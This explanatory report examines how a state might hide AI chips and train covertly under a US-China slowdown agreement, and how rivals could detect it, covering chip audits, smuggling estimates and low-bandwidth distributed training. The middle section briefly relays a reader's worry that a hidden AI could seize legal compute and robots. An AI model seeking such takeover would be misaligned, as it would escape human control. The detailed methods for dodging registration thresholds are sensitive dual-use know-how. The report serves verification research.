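# Covert distributed AI training under a slowdown agreement, and how rival states could discover it

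## What a covert AI project is and how scenarios model one

A covert AI project is AI development that a state or a company hides in breach of an agreement or a regulation. Researchers are most concerned about a case in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, but one of them hides some of its AI chips and keeps training in secret. The other then has to judge how many chips are hidden, how dangerous a system they could produce, and how soon inspectors or intelligence services would find them.

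Nobody has observed a covert AI project that violates a slowdown agreement, because no such agreement exists yet. Researchers rely mostly on simulations and written scenarios. Chip smuggling, however, is already happening. Smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s (a standard AI chip) into China through 2025, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026), a report by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware.

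The main models come from two works. *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit group of forecasters, lays out a US-Chinese slowdown called Plan A. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman 2026) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI until it can be done safely. The paper simulates a developer who splits a large training run between many small sites to stay below the size that would draw a regulator's attention.

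### Chips, training and FLOP

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them until the model gives good answers. Training is almost entirely multiplication and addition, and AI chips do enormous numbers of these operations at the same time. Engineers measure the work in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert a mixed stock of them into H100-equivalents (H100e), the unit used in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* and in most of the research on covert projects. One H100e is the capacity of one H100 chip, about 990 trillion operations a second in the 16-bit number format.

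Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, and software adjusts the parameters after each batch of predictions to reduce the errors. In reinforcement learning, which follows, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely.

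The standard formula for the computation in a pretraining run is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of text fragments (tokens) and C is the total number of operations (FLOP). The 6 stands for roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. Rahman uses a figure of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, which has 405 billion parameters, and this implies about 15.6 trillion tokens. A single H100 chip running at its full rated speed would take about 1,200 years to do that much computation. Developers therefore put thousands of chips in one building and connect them with very fast links, because the chips must constantly exchange their corrections.

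Rahman simulates only pretraining, which needs the most computation and the most traffic between chips. That makes it the hardest stage to spread over many places, and an evader who manages it will find the later stages comparatively easy. Simulating only pretraining is a sensible way to test whether evasion is possible, but it leaves out a shorter route, in which a state starts from a model it finished before the agreement and uses its hidden chips for reinforcement learning.

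The main reason to count chips and FLOP, rather than something closer to the danger itself, is that the other ingredients of AI are hard to count. A researcher can carry an algorithm in their head, but chips are physical objects, and few companies make them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a blogger who wrote a little of the scenario's text, lists Nvidia and Huawei as designers and TSMC, Intel and SMIC as manufacturers, all within reach of the US or Chinese government. Large collections of chips are also conspicuous. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading AI supercomputer of March 2025, xAI's Colossus, needed about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 households.

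Training computation is also a rough proxy for a model's capability, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025), and lawmakers already rely on it. The EU's AI Act requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and California's SB 53 imposes transparency duties on developers who train models with more than 10^26 FLOP.

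Compute becomes a worse proxy for capability over time because better algorithms extract more from each FLOP, so a fixed threshold allows stronger systems every year. A slowdown that relies on counting chips can therefore work only for a limited time. Astral Codex Ten argues that once academic-grade hardware is enough to train a dangerous system, anyone could be hiding one, and two states that distrust each other can no longer make a deal that holds.

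### One coordinator or many contributors

A government with secret sites and a crowd of volunteers on the internet can both train one model in many places, and policy debates often confuse these two kinds of training. Kryś and colleagues separate them by who is in charge. In distributed training, one coordinator uses several distant pools of chips, as OpenAI did when it trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres. Decentralised training has no central body in control and uses chips provided by a community of contributors. INTELLECT-1 was trained this way, on chips lent by many contributors in many locations.

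A state's covert project is distributed training. It has a budget, a chain of command and somebody who can switch it off, so a rival government has someone to accuse and something to demand. With a decentralised network there may be neither, and Kryś and colleagues worry that no authority could shut down a mature one, although no network was fully decentralised when they wrote. This is a real problem for regulators, but it is different from a treaty partner cheating.

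Open and covert distributed training use the same techniques. Each site trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data, then synchronises it with the other copies. Newer methods need far less synchronisation, often as much as 500 times less, so ordinary internet connections may be enough. By 2025, startups had used such methods to pretrain models of about 10 billion parameters on chips in different continents, though these models did worse on benchmarks than others of similar size. Verifiers can therefore learn something from these open experiments about what a government could do in secret, although a government can afford better chips and private cables and must also keep everyone involved quiet.

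### The two agreements in the models

What counts as cheating depends on the deal, and the two models assume very different deals.

Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as essentially an arms control agreement, in which the United States and China jointly regulate frontier AI so that each can take its time without fear that the other will cut corners. According to Astral Codex Ten, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into licensed data centres that each side may audit. The monitoring equipment for these declared data centres would take a year or two to develop. Companies continue to train and sell models below a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time and by the same amount. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems on the level of the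 best human experts and use these to work on making stronger ones safe. Superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, arrives in 2040, rather than in 2030 as it would have without the agreement.

MIRI's agreement, which Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, is much stricter. It would ban pretraining above 10^24 FLOP and fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) above 10^23, and would allow training between 10^22 and 10^24 only under monitoring. A coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster above 16 H100e, which is about two standard servers. For comparison, Rahman cites 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 and an estimate of 2.1 × 10^25 for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023. The pretraining limit is about a twentieth of the GPT-4 estimate.

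The agreement's two main thresholds limit cluster size and training compute. The largest unregistered cluster allowed, 16 H100s, performs 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second at full rated speed, so it would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP by itself. In practice it would take longer, because no run reaches the rated speed, though lower-precision formats recover some of the loss. Several such clusters working together could reach the threshold sooner. The draft already forbade this by counting chips as one cluster if they shared a site, had more than 25 gigabits per second of bandwidth between them, or worked on a task together. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) concedes that the ban would be hard to enforce, because an owner whose small cluster was discovered could deny that it belonged to anything larger. MIRI has since added a memory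 limit of 1,280 gigabytes per unregistered cluster. A model has to fit into the memory of the chips that train it, so this limit catches groups of slower chips with ample memory that the speed limit would miss.

Under MIRI's rules, even a fairly small secret training run is a serious breach. An undeclared site also breaches Plan A, but there the hidden project has to compete with legal AI that keeps improving. Replying to a reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement, one of the scenario's authors argued that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little geopolitical advantage under Plan A. It might gain a good deal in a world that had dismantled its chip industry, where a few more years of secret research could put it far ahead of everyone else. The same reasoning applies to any long halt. The reader thought a hidden AI would be more dangerous under Plan A, because it could try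 to take over the huge legal stock of computing power and robots, whereas in a world with little of either, even a very clever AI would have to build its factories and armies in plain sight.

The author compares the hidden AI with the legal ones, while the reader asks what the hidden AI could seize. A strict halt leaves less to seize, but it also makes a small secret lead matter more.

In reality, the United States and China have not agreed to either design. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the two governments agreed on a dialogue about AI risks and a channel for reporting AI incidents. In November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), they reached an understanding on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no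 written statement from the November talks contains that understanding. Neither step limits training or provides for counting chips.

### Plan A as a stress test

Plan A is a prescriptive scenario, a detailed year-by-year story of what its authors think governments should do. The AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The scenario stipulates that the American government makes only good decisions, while everyone else behaves as the authors expect them to in reality, including cheating when it benefits them. These assumptions affect how the scenario's numbers can be used.

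The scenario has inspectors locate 98.5% of existing chips while China hides the remaining 1.5%. This is a stress test, which assumes that China hides as much as it plausibly could and then examines whether the plan survives. It is not a forecast that China would sign such an agreement, or that it would cheat if it did. The result depends on the scenario's assumptions, including a generous one about the competence of the American government. A less competent government would find fewer chips, leaving a larger share hidden.

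Readers of the announcement disagreed about whether either state would attempt a covert project. One thought that governments frightened enough of AI to sign an agreement would be too frightened to cheat. Another replied that fear changes only where they set the limit, and that each side would gain by going slightly past it, whatever it was. The first answered that countries sometimes keep their word even when it does not benefit them. Both models assume that the attempt happens. That seems right for designing a verification regime, since an agreement between rivals has to work even when one of them is trying to break it. However, the results describe the danger if someone cheats, which is greater than the overall danger.

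### From hidden chips to a response

The calculation runs through a chain of quantities, each of which feeds the next.

1. **Chips hidden**: how much capacity, in H100e, the cheating state keeps out of the count.
2. **Site layout**: how many places hold those chips, how large each place is, and what connects them.
3. **Efficiency**: how much useful training remains after the losses from slow connections and from copies of the model that drift apart.
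4. **Pace of progress**: how fast that amount of training, together with the project's own research and any ideas it picks up from outside, leads to more capable systems.
5. **Chance of discovery**: how likely the rival is to find the project in any given year, through satellites, chip records, informants or inspections.
6. **Response**: what the rival does once it is sure, or nearly sure.

Rahman's study is strongest on layout and efficiency, and it also examines countermeasures. The AI Futures Project concentrates on the number of hidden chips and the pace of progress. The results of one can't be applied directly to the other, because Rahman's evader wants to finish a single model within two years, while the cheating state in Plan A runs a research programme that may last more than a decade.

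A covert project also faces trade-offs. Many small sites are harder to see from above than one large one, but they waste more computation and need more technicians, any of whom might reveal the project. Hiding more chips speeds up progress but leaves more missing chips for an auditor to notice.

The covert project succeeds if it reaches a dangerous capability before the rival has both found it and acted. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of discovery is a constant 20% a year. A project that needs three years then stays hidden about half the time (0.8^3 ≈ 0.51), and one that needs ten years about one time in nine (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11). Slowing the project can therefore protect the agreement as well as better surveillance can. A constant rate likely overstates the chance of discovery in later years, though, because a project that has escaped notice for five years is probably one of the better-hidden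 ones.

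## How many AI chips could escape registration

Auditors estimate the number of hidden chips by starting with all the AI chips that factories have made, then subtracting those that inspectors have located and those that owners can prove they destroyed. The remainder includes any hidden chips, but also broken chips that were scrapped without paperwork, chips that a reseller miscounted, and small holdings that the agreement never required anyone to register.

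The Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's inventory of the company's sites counted only about 86,000, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised by Epoch AI. Nobody has proved where the other 50,000 or so went, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

A worldwide chip count has to be very accurate. One of Plan A's authors put the stock in the scenario at about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029. If auditors misjudged the number of chips factories had made by 1%, they would be off by about 2 million H100e, which is more than Plan A predicts a covert project would obtain.

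### Finding the chips that already exist

Millions of AI chips already exist, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, knew of no attempt to track them centrally. Scher and Thiergart would still rather look for chips than for data centres, because only a small fraction of the world's tens of thousands of data centres hold AI chips, and because a state can split a training run between several buildings. In their low-tech version of chip tracking, which could start with existing tools, each country would declare where its chips are, a registry would record every change of owner and location, and inspectors would visit the declared sites to check a random sample.

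Random checks work well against an operator who removes chips after declaring them. Suppose 1.5% of the chips on a site's list are missing. An inspector who picks 200 listed chips at random and looks for them has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.985^200 ≈ 0.95), whether the list has 10,000 entries or 100,000. But sampling the registry can't reveal chips that were never registered, which a covert project would prefer to use. To find those, auditors need information that the cheating state did not supply.

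Sales records seem to be the best way to estimate how many chips have escaped registration. MIRI's draft agreement calls for collecting several years of them from chip designers, server makers and distributors, and comparing them with what owners report (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The drafters expect that even a classified government programme bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Foreign inspectors might see only samples of the records, since companies and governments regard them as sensitive.

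The draft also requires everyone who owns more than 16 H100e of chips to report them. This helps a government find chips that its own companies and universities hold. It does much less to reveal chips the government is hiding, since the government can report everyone's chips except its own. Scher and colleagues rate mandatory reporting as very useful for international verification too, but that seems right only if inspectors can compare the reports with sales records from outside the country.

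Inspectors would start with the largest clusters. The draft's deadlines closely follow the time that a cluster would need, working alone at full rated speed, to reach the agreement's ban on training above 10^24 FLOP:

| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for registration | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | about 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
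| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

For most cluster sizes, then, inspectors arrive before the cluster could finish a forbidden training run. The very largest clusters are an exception, so under the draft, governments monitor every cluster above 1,000 H100e before the agreement takes effect, and staff go to the major data centres on the first day to stop anyone from carrying chips out. Clusters that worked together could also finish a forbidden run before the later deadlines.

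Most chips would come under monitoring early, even though most clusters would not. Scher and colleagues fitted a curve to data on known AI supercomputers, and it puts the great majority of chips in a few very large sites. This is reassuring about companies, which build large sites because they are efficient, but less so about a state that planned to cheat, which would put its chips where registration comes last.

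The threshold also lets some chips go unregistered legally. If ten thousand small firms and university departments each kept one cluster of the maximum unregistered size, 16 H100e, they would hold 160,000 H100e in total.

### Why new chips are easier to control

Old chips are scattered among their buyers, but new cutting-edge AI chips come from fewer than 20 fabrication facilities, by Scher and Thiergart's count. Auditors can record each batch as it leaves the factory and follow it through final assembly to a licensed data centre. They can also track the lithography machines that print the circuits. Scher and Thiergart think this would probably prevent secret chip production for years.

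The United States also produces far more AI chips than China. David Feith, in a Hudson Institute publication, cites estimates by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, that put American production in 2026 at about 6.89 million chips of the B300 type, Nvidia's successor to the H100, and Huawei's at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. American records would therefore cover most of the world's new chips but not Huawei's, and Huawei's output is highly uncertain. A B300 has more than twice the capacity of an H100, so the low and high estimates of Huawei's output for that one year differ by more than 200,000 H100e. Inspectors inside Chinese factories could resolve that uncertainty, which outside analysts probably can't do.

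Controlling the chip supply would be harder than Astral Codex Ten suggests. It calls this "easy" because the two governments would simply tell the factories to ship only to licensed customers, but a customer can be a front for another buyer. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that Huawei used shell companies to buy more than two million advanced chip dies, in violation of American export controls. (A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip, and a finished AI chip can contain two.) The manufacturer, TSMC, presumably knew how many dies it had made and shipped, so the failure was in identifying the real buyer. Besides licensing customers, the governments would therefore need an auditor to check that the chips arrive and stay where they were sent.

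IFP also reports that plans for American controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component that AI chips need, leaked almost six months before the controls took effect in December 2024, and that Huawei used the time to stockpile a year's supply. Negotiations over a slowdown agreement would give much longer notice.

Timing matters because the stock of chips is growing fast. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of roughly 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. To reach 200 million by the start of 2029, it would have to double about every eleven months, so more than half of the chips in the count would be less than a year old. This would help auditors, since recent sales leave fresh records and the sellers still remember their customers. It would also help a state that expected an agreement, because more chips would come onto the market in the year before the agreement took effect than in all previous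 years together.

### How a hidden stock shrinks

Once factories are under control, a covert project can't easily replace the chips it loses. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement thought, without giving a source, that AI chips mostly break after about five years of use, and asked whether this would cripple a hidden project. As an illustration, if 15% of the working chips failed each year, a hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e would fall to about 670,000 after five years and 300,000 after ten. Chips in storage would probably last longer than chips in constant use, but the project couldn't train on them while they were stored.

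Chips become outdated even while they still work. A legal company replaces old chips when newer ones do the same work for less electricity, but the covert project has to keep running its old ones. The project's share of the world's computing power also shrinks whenever the legal stock grows.

When a hidden chip fails, nobody reports it, so the auditors' count of missing chips stays the same while the real hidden capacity declines. Auditors could estimate this decline by measuring how quickly each type of chip fails in declared data centres and applying those rates to the missing ones. For legal chips, the difficulty is that a reported failure may be false. An owner who says that a thousand chips broke may be telling the truth or may have moved them elsewhere. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price, so that officials can certify their destruction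 and nobody can repair them for use at an unmonitored site.

### Plan A's estimates and their denominators

The AI Futures Project's covert project supplement, as quoted by a reader in an online discussion, gives a central estimate that China would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI-relevant compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States "unambiguous evidence of violation". The estimate assumes that the United States carries out Plan A competently and that China begins a competent diversion effort one year before the deal. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100e, and the AI Futures Project replied that this figure does not yet account for detection. In another discussion, a scenario author said that one branch assumes a smaller project, with about 500,000 H100e.

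The estimate uses a standard of unambiguous evidence, so it includes cases in which American intelligence has strong suspicions and even some proof, as long as the proof leaves room for denial. A government willing to act on weaker evidence would leave China with fewer chips.

The better-known figure, 98.5% of chips traced, is ambiguous. Astral Codex Ten applies it first to all existing chips and later to China's chips alone, and the two readings are more than ten times apart. Epoch AI's estimates imply that China held about 9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including smuggled chips. If that share still held in 2029, China would have about 18 million of the 200 million H100e, and the various figures would compare as follows:

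| Figure | Hidden chips (H100e) | Share of the world's | Share of China's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the interval | 200,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 1.5% of China's chips | 270,000 | 0.14% | 1.5% |
| Branch of the scenario | 500,000 | 0.25% | 2.8% |
| Median before detection | 1.5 million | 0.75% | 8% |
| High end of the interval | 2.8 million | 1.4% | 16% |
| 1.5% of the world's chips | 3 million | 1.5% | 17% |

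The 98.5% figure fits the supplement better if it refers to chips worldwide, as a cautious round number just beyond the high end of the interval. If it refers only to China's chips, the hidden stock would be less than a fifth of the authors' median. At that median, inspectors would be tracing about 92% of China's chips, which is much less reassuring for an American negotiator than 98.5%.

Hiding the median amount, 1.5 million H100e, would also be a large operation. At the growth rate above, with its share unchanged, China would buy or make somewhat more than 9 million H100e in the year before the deal. It would have to divert about a sixth of them, unless it had begun earlier or already had an uncounted stock.

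The team behind these numbers says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. The interval also depends on the one-year head start. A state that began preparing three years ahead could divert chips before anyone was watching closely, although far fewer chips existed then.

### What chip smuggling shows

Smuggling into China is the best available test of these figures because it is the only large-scale diversion of AI chips that anyone has studied. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e were smuggled, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of all the AI compute in China. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more compute than legal imports and domestic factories combined.

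Epoch AI based the estimate on both the diversion of chips from legitimate supply chains and their sale in China, reasoning that every smuggled chip must go through both steps.

At the supply end, the researchers collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025, which allege that about 282,000 H100e were diverted. Almost 90% of these come from two cases, one involving Megaspeed and the other a group of employees at the server maker Supermicro, whom American prosecutors accuse of diverting servers worth $2.5 billion. The researchers reduced the total because courts have not yet tested many of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China. They then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and got a median of 530,000.

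The second correction matters most. Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of diversion is detected. Its report gives the range as 10% to 80% in one place and 10% to 60% in another. The assumption is based on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, not on measurements of chip diversion. The same documented cases imply eight times as much smuggling at 10% detection as at 80%, and Epoch AI concedes that the evidence does not settle which rate is closer to the truth.

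Epoch AI based one estimate on sales, multiplying the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. Newspaper reporters had found between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024, and Epoch AI allowed for 38 to 150. Sales per dealer are far less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Including chips that bypass the dealers, the median estimate is 700,000. The combined estimate gives more weight to the supply data, because the indictments contain specific quantities.

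The two methods roughly agree, which supports their results. Their agreement with other researchers' estimates is weaker evidence. CNAS (2025), the Center for a New American Security in Washington, estimated that smugglers brought about 140,000 chips into China in 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used that number to project a total of 452,000 H100e through 2025. Epoch AI also took much of its dealer model from CNAS, so all three depend partly on the same guesses about the Chinese market. There is little direct evidence. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, which implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but they warned that the sellers' figures were patchy and probably unreliable.

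Official records reveal much less of the trade than indictments do. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went to Hong Kong and mainland China through other Asian countries. Scher and colleagues price 16 H100s at about $500,000. At that rate, $13.4 million would buy about 430 chips, less than 0.1% of Epoch AI's median. C4ADS says its counts almost certainly understate the trade. The purchases it found were often small items in much larger contracts, and its method could count only chips named in a document. The search showed that even buyers with ties to the Chinese state leave some records,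 but auditors who relied on public records alone would miss nearly all of the trade.

Compared with this history, Plan A's estimate looks reasonable in absolute numbers but low as a share of the world's chips. The 660,000 smuggled H100e are a little under half of Plan A's median, but the world had only a ninth as many chips then as in Plan A's scenario. Smugglers had moved about 3% of the world's AI compute into China by the end of 2025, and even the bottom of Epoch AI's range is about 1.3%, close to the top of Plan A's interval. Plan A therefore assumes that a joint regime would perform far better than export controls have, even against a national government.

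### From export controls to a mutual agreement

Fewer chips would probably go missing under a mutual agreement than under today's export controls. American officials now enforce those controls without an inventory of the chips and without help from the Chinese government, and selling restricted chips is legal inside China. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a discussion of the 2025 export rules, compared checking data centres without knowing where the chips are to searching for a needle in a haystack. A mutual agreement would begin with an inventory, put inspectors in factories and data centres on both sides, and oblige Beijing to close down the dealers. Much of the present trade in restricted chips is commercial, and it would probably shrink once buyers could no longer use the chips openly.

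A state project would be harder to detect than private dealers are. Reporters find dealers because dealers have to look for customers, and Epoch AI notes that journalists have much more trouble learning about schemes that a buyer arranges internally. A government does not need to advertise, and it runs the customs service and the police and can put pressure on anyone who keeps domestic sales records. Epoch AI's detection rate of one in four describes private smugglers, so it offers little guidance about a state. Evidence of smuggling into China also does not cover chips that Chinese factories make and never declare, because export controls do not apply to them.

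Discovery would probably be slow under an agreement too. In the Supermicro case, a long time passed between the American government's hold on shipments to the suspected front company and the public indictment. But one discovery can expose years of earlier deals, because investigators who identify a middleman can go back through all of its purchases. Auditors might therefore account for some of the missing chips long after the agreement began.

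Smuggled chips already in China would be a problem from the first day of any agreement. American sales records list the wrong owners for them, and often the wrong country, so the Chinese government could leave them out of its declaration without hiding anything new. Scher and colleagues propose paying owners to hand over their chips or move them into monitored buildings, and the same offer could bring smuggled chips into the count. The US government would then have to accept several hundred thousand chips as legitimate even though they reached China in violation of US law.

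## How hidden training could be laid out across sites

A state that has kept chips out of the count still has to install them somewhere and make them work together. It could put them all in one large data centre, divide them between several medium-sized ones joined by fast links, or scatter them across small nodes that each stay below the registration threshold.

Electricity use illustrates the difference. According to Epoch AI's October 2025 design study, *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?*, 10 gigawatts would run about 3.7 million Nvidia GB200 chips, each equivalent to a little over two H100s. That comes to about 1.2 kilowatts per H100e, roughly what one household uses. The table applies this figure to Plan A's median hidden stock of 1.5 million H100e and to the 16 H100e threshold in MIRI's draft agreement. The division into ten medium sites is illustrative.

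| | One large site | Medium sites | Small nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | 1 | 10 | about 94,000 |
| Capacity of each | 1.5 million H100e | 150,000 H100e | 16 H100e |
| Power at each | 1.8 GW | 180 MW | 19 kW |
| Data between sites | none | full updates at every step, or reduced updates less often | compressed updates every few dozen steps |
| What each site exposes | a huge building and power supply | a large building and grid connection, perhaps new fibre | little |
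| What the whole project exposes | one construction project, one workforce | several of each | purchases, premises and technicians in tens of thousands of places |

Splitting the chips across many sites makes each site less conspicuous but gives the rival more chances to find one. If each of 94,000 small nodes independently had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of attracting an inspector's attention, the chance that at least one did so in a given year would be about 61% (1 − 0.99999^94,000). Finding one node might not expose the rest, though, whereas finding a single large site would probably end the project.

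### One large site

For training alone, a single site is best. The chips share very fast links, no training data has to leave the site, and the same technicians can repair everything. Rahman notes that a small team inside one secure facility could in principle run the whole operation, so fewer people would need to know about it.

The power supply is much harder to hide. A site with 1.5 million H100e would draw about six times as much power as Colossus did in March 2025, and Rahman considers data centres on the frontier scale impossible to hide. The site would need either a very large grid connection or its own power station. Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than one gigawatt of off-grid generation, which would require something like a major gas pipeline. China has high-voltage lines that carry more than 10 GW, so it could probably supply such a site more easily than the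 United States could, but anyone who traced the line would find the site.

A smaller project, at the low end of Plan A's interval (200,000 H100e), would draw about 240 MW at a single site. That is less extreme, but it is still as much as OpenAI's conspicuous data centre in Abilene, Texas, drew when Epoch AI wrote its study.

### Why distance is a problem

In ordinary training, many replicas of the model work on different parts of the same batch of text. Each calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections, one for each parameter. The replicas average their gradients, all apply the same correction, and only then begin the next step.

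A training step takes as long as its slowest participant. *Agora* (2026), a paper on pretraining over the internet, cites Meta's Llama 3.1-405B, whose training suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, even though it ran on a purpose-built cluster with fast, uniform connections. Most of the interruptions came from faulty chips or memory.

The method is far too slow over ordinary internet connections. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) considers training a model like DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, at a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second. Each exchange of gradients would take about eight days, and training requires about 235,000 exchanges, so the full run would take around 5,000 years.

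A developer can either build much faster links or exchange much less data. Large companies have mostly built faster links, while startups working over the internet have had to exchange less data.

### Medium sites with fast links

Epoch AI designed its 10 GW network for companies that want to train openly but can't get enough electricity in one place. A 4,800 km ring of fibre would connect 23 data centres in the eastern United States, each near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW of spare capacity.

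The hypothetical training run is about 100 times the size of the one for Grok 4, which Epoch AI took to be the largest so far. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and training it in 100 days would mean completing a step about every five seconds. Epoch AI wanted the exchange between sites to add no more than 5% to this, or a quarter of a second. Light takes about 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the network, which leaves nearly all of that time for sending the gradients. Sending them that fast would require 6 petabits per second between neighbouring sites, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

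Even so, Epoch AI puts the cost of the network at $410 million, less than 1% of what the data centres would cost to build, so a government that could afford the chips could also afford the network. Smaller models also need less capacity. Training a one-trillion-parameter model at the same pace would take about 80 terabits per second, a little over 1% of the capacity in Epoch AI's estimate.

Companies already train this way over shorter distances. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and Nvidia has tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research company, describes a cluster of Google sites around Council Bluffs and Omaha, three about 15 miles apart and another about 50 miles away. Google was upgrading sites in the region with high-bandwidth fibre.

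Epoch AI still expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power for it. Every long-distance link adds a point of failure, and building in many places means dealing with many permitting authorities. A covert project would face the same engineering problems but could not openly ask for help.

Much of such a network would also be visible. Most of the sites would be construction projects of hundreds of megawatts, and Epoch AI assumes that workers would bury the fibre along major highways. But verifiers shouldn't rely on seeing new trenches, because Kryś and colleagues note that the United States already has a large amount of unused fibre in the ground. Newer training methods can also work with far less network capacity.

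### Exchanging updates less often

Rahman traces these methods to local SGD, which Stich introduced in 2019. Each replica trains independently for H steps, then the replicas average their parameters. If H is 100, they communicate once for every 100 times in ordinary training. But the replicas' parameters drift apart between averaging steps, and averaging several good models does not necessarily produce a good one.

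DiLoCo, which Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2023, handles the averaging better. Call the shared parameters at the start of a round θ and those of replica m after H steps alone θₘ. With M replicas, the average change is

Δ = (1/M) × Σ (θ − θₘ)

The system treats Δ as a gradient and uses it to update θ. Simply subtracting Δ would give the plain average of the replicas. DiLoCo also adds momentum, so each update carries over part of the direction of earlier ones. Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), report that adding momentum produces a much better model than plain averaging.

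DiLoCo's traffic comes in bursts. The links are idle for H steps, then carry the whole model at once while the chips wait. Streaming DiLoCo divides the parameters into fragments and synchronises them in turn, so a little data flows all the time. The replicas also keep training while a fragment is in transit and merge the averaged version a few steps later. According to Douillard and colleagues, a short delay makes little difference to model quality.

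Compression reduces the traffic further. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained over the internet by groups of chips called peers. For every 4,096 numbers in its update, a peer sent only the 64 largest. Each took 2 bits for a rough value and 12 bits for its position, so the update averaged about 0.22 bits per parameter instead of the usual 32, a reduction of about 146 times. The peer recorded what it left out and added this to later updates.

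The two savings multiply. Covenant-72B has 72.7 billion parameters, and its peers completed 30 steps in 20 minutes, or one every 40 seconds. The upload from each peer would therefore be:

| Method | Size of one update | Frequency | Average upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange at every step, uncompressed | 291 GB | every 40 seconds | 58 gigabits per second |
| H = 30, uncompressed | 291 GB | every 20 minutes | 1.9 gigabits per second |
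| H = 30 with 146-fold compression | 2 GB | every 20 minutes | 13 megabits per second |

Together they cut the traffic by a factor of about 4,400 (30 × 146), to a level that a household broadband connection could carry.

Downloads take more bandwidth than uploads, because every Covenant peer fetched the updates of all the others. With 20 peers, each downloads at an average of about 250 megabits per second. With 1,000, this would rise to about 13 gigabits per second, so Covenant's arrangement would have to change for a network of thousands of nodes. Longer intervals and heavier compression can also make the model worse, and the degradation grows with the number of replicas, as calculated in the next section.

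### Broken chips and mixed chips

Streaming DiLoCo still keeps the replicas in step, so one slow site delays the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this requirement. Each group of chips, called a learner, trains at its own speed and sends fragments of its parameters to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser waits briefly, merges the fragments that have arrived, and gives more weight to learners that have processed more text. A learner that breaks down misses some rounds and collects the current parameters when it returns.

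Douillard and colleagues tested this with simulated failures. They assumed 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. Eight decoupled learners spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a conventional system that could drop failed chips and continue. The researchers also applied the same pattern of failures to a real training run of a 5-billion-parameter model, using thousands of chips rather than millions. The model's test scores were about as good as those from conventional training.

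The researchers also combined two generations of Google chips in one run. The slowest learners were 18% behind the fastest, and the researchers added further random variation. The decoupled system lost no time to waiting, whereas a fully synchronised one lost 16% of its time, and the two models scored about the same. When the researchers removed the short wait before each merge, average accuracy on image tasks fell from 37% to 26%.

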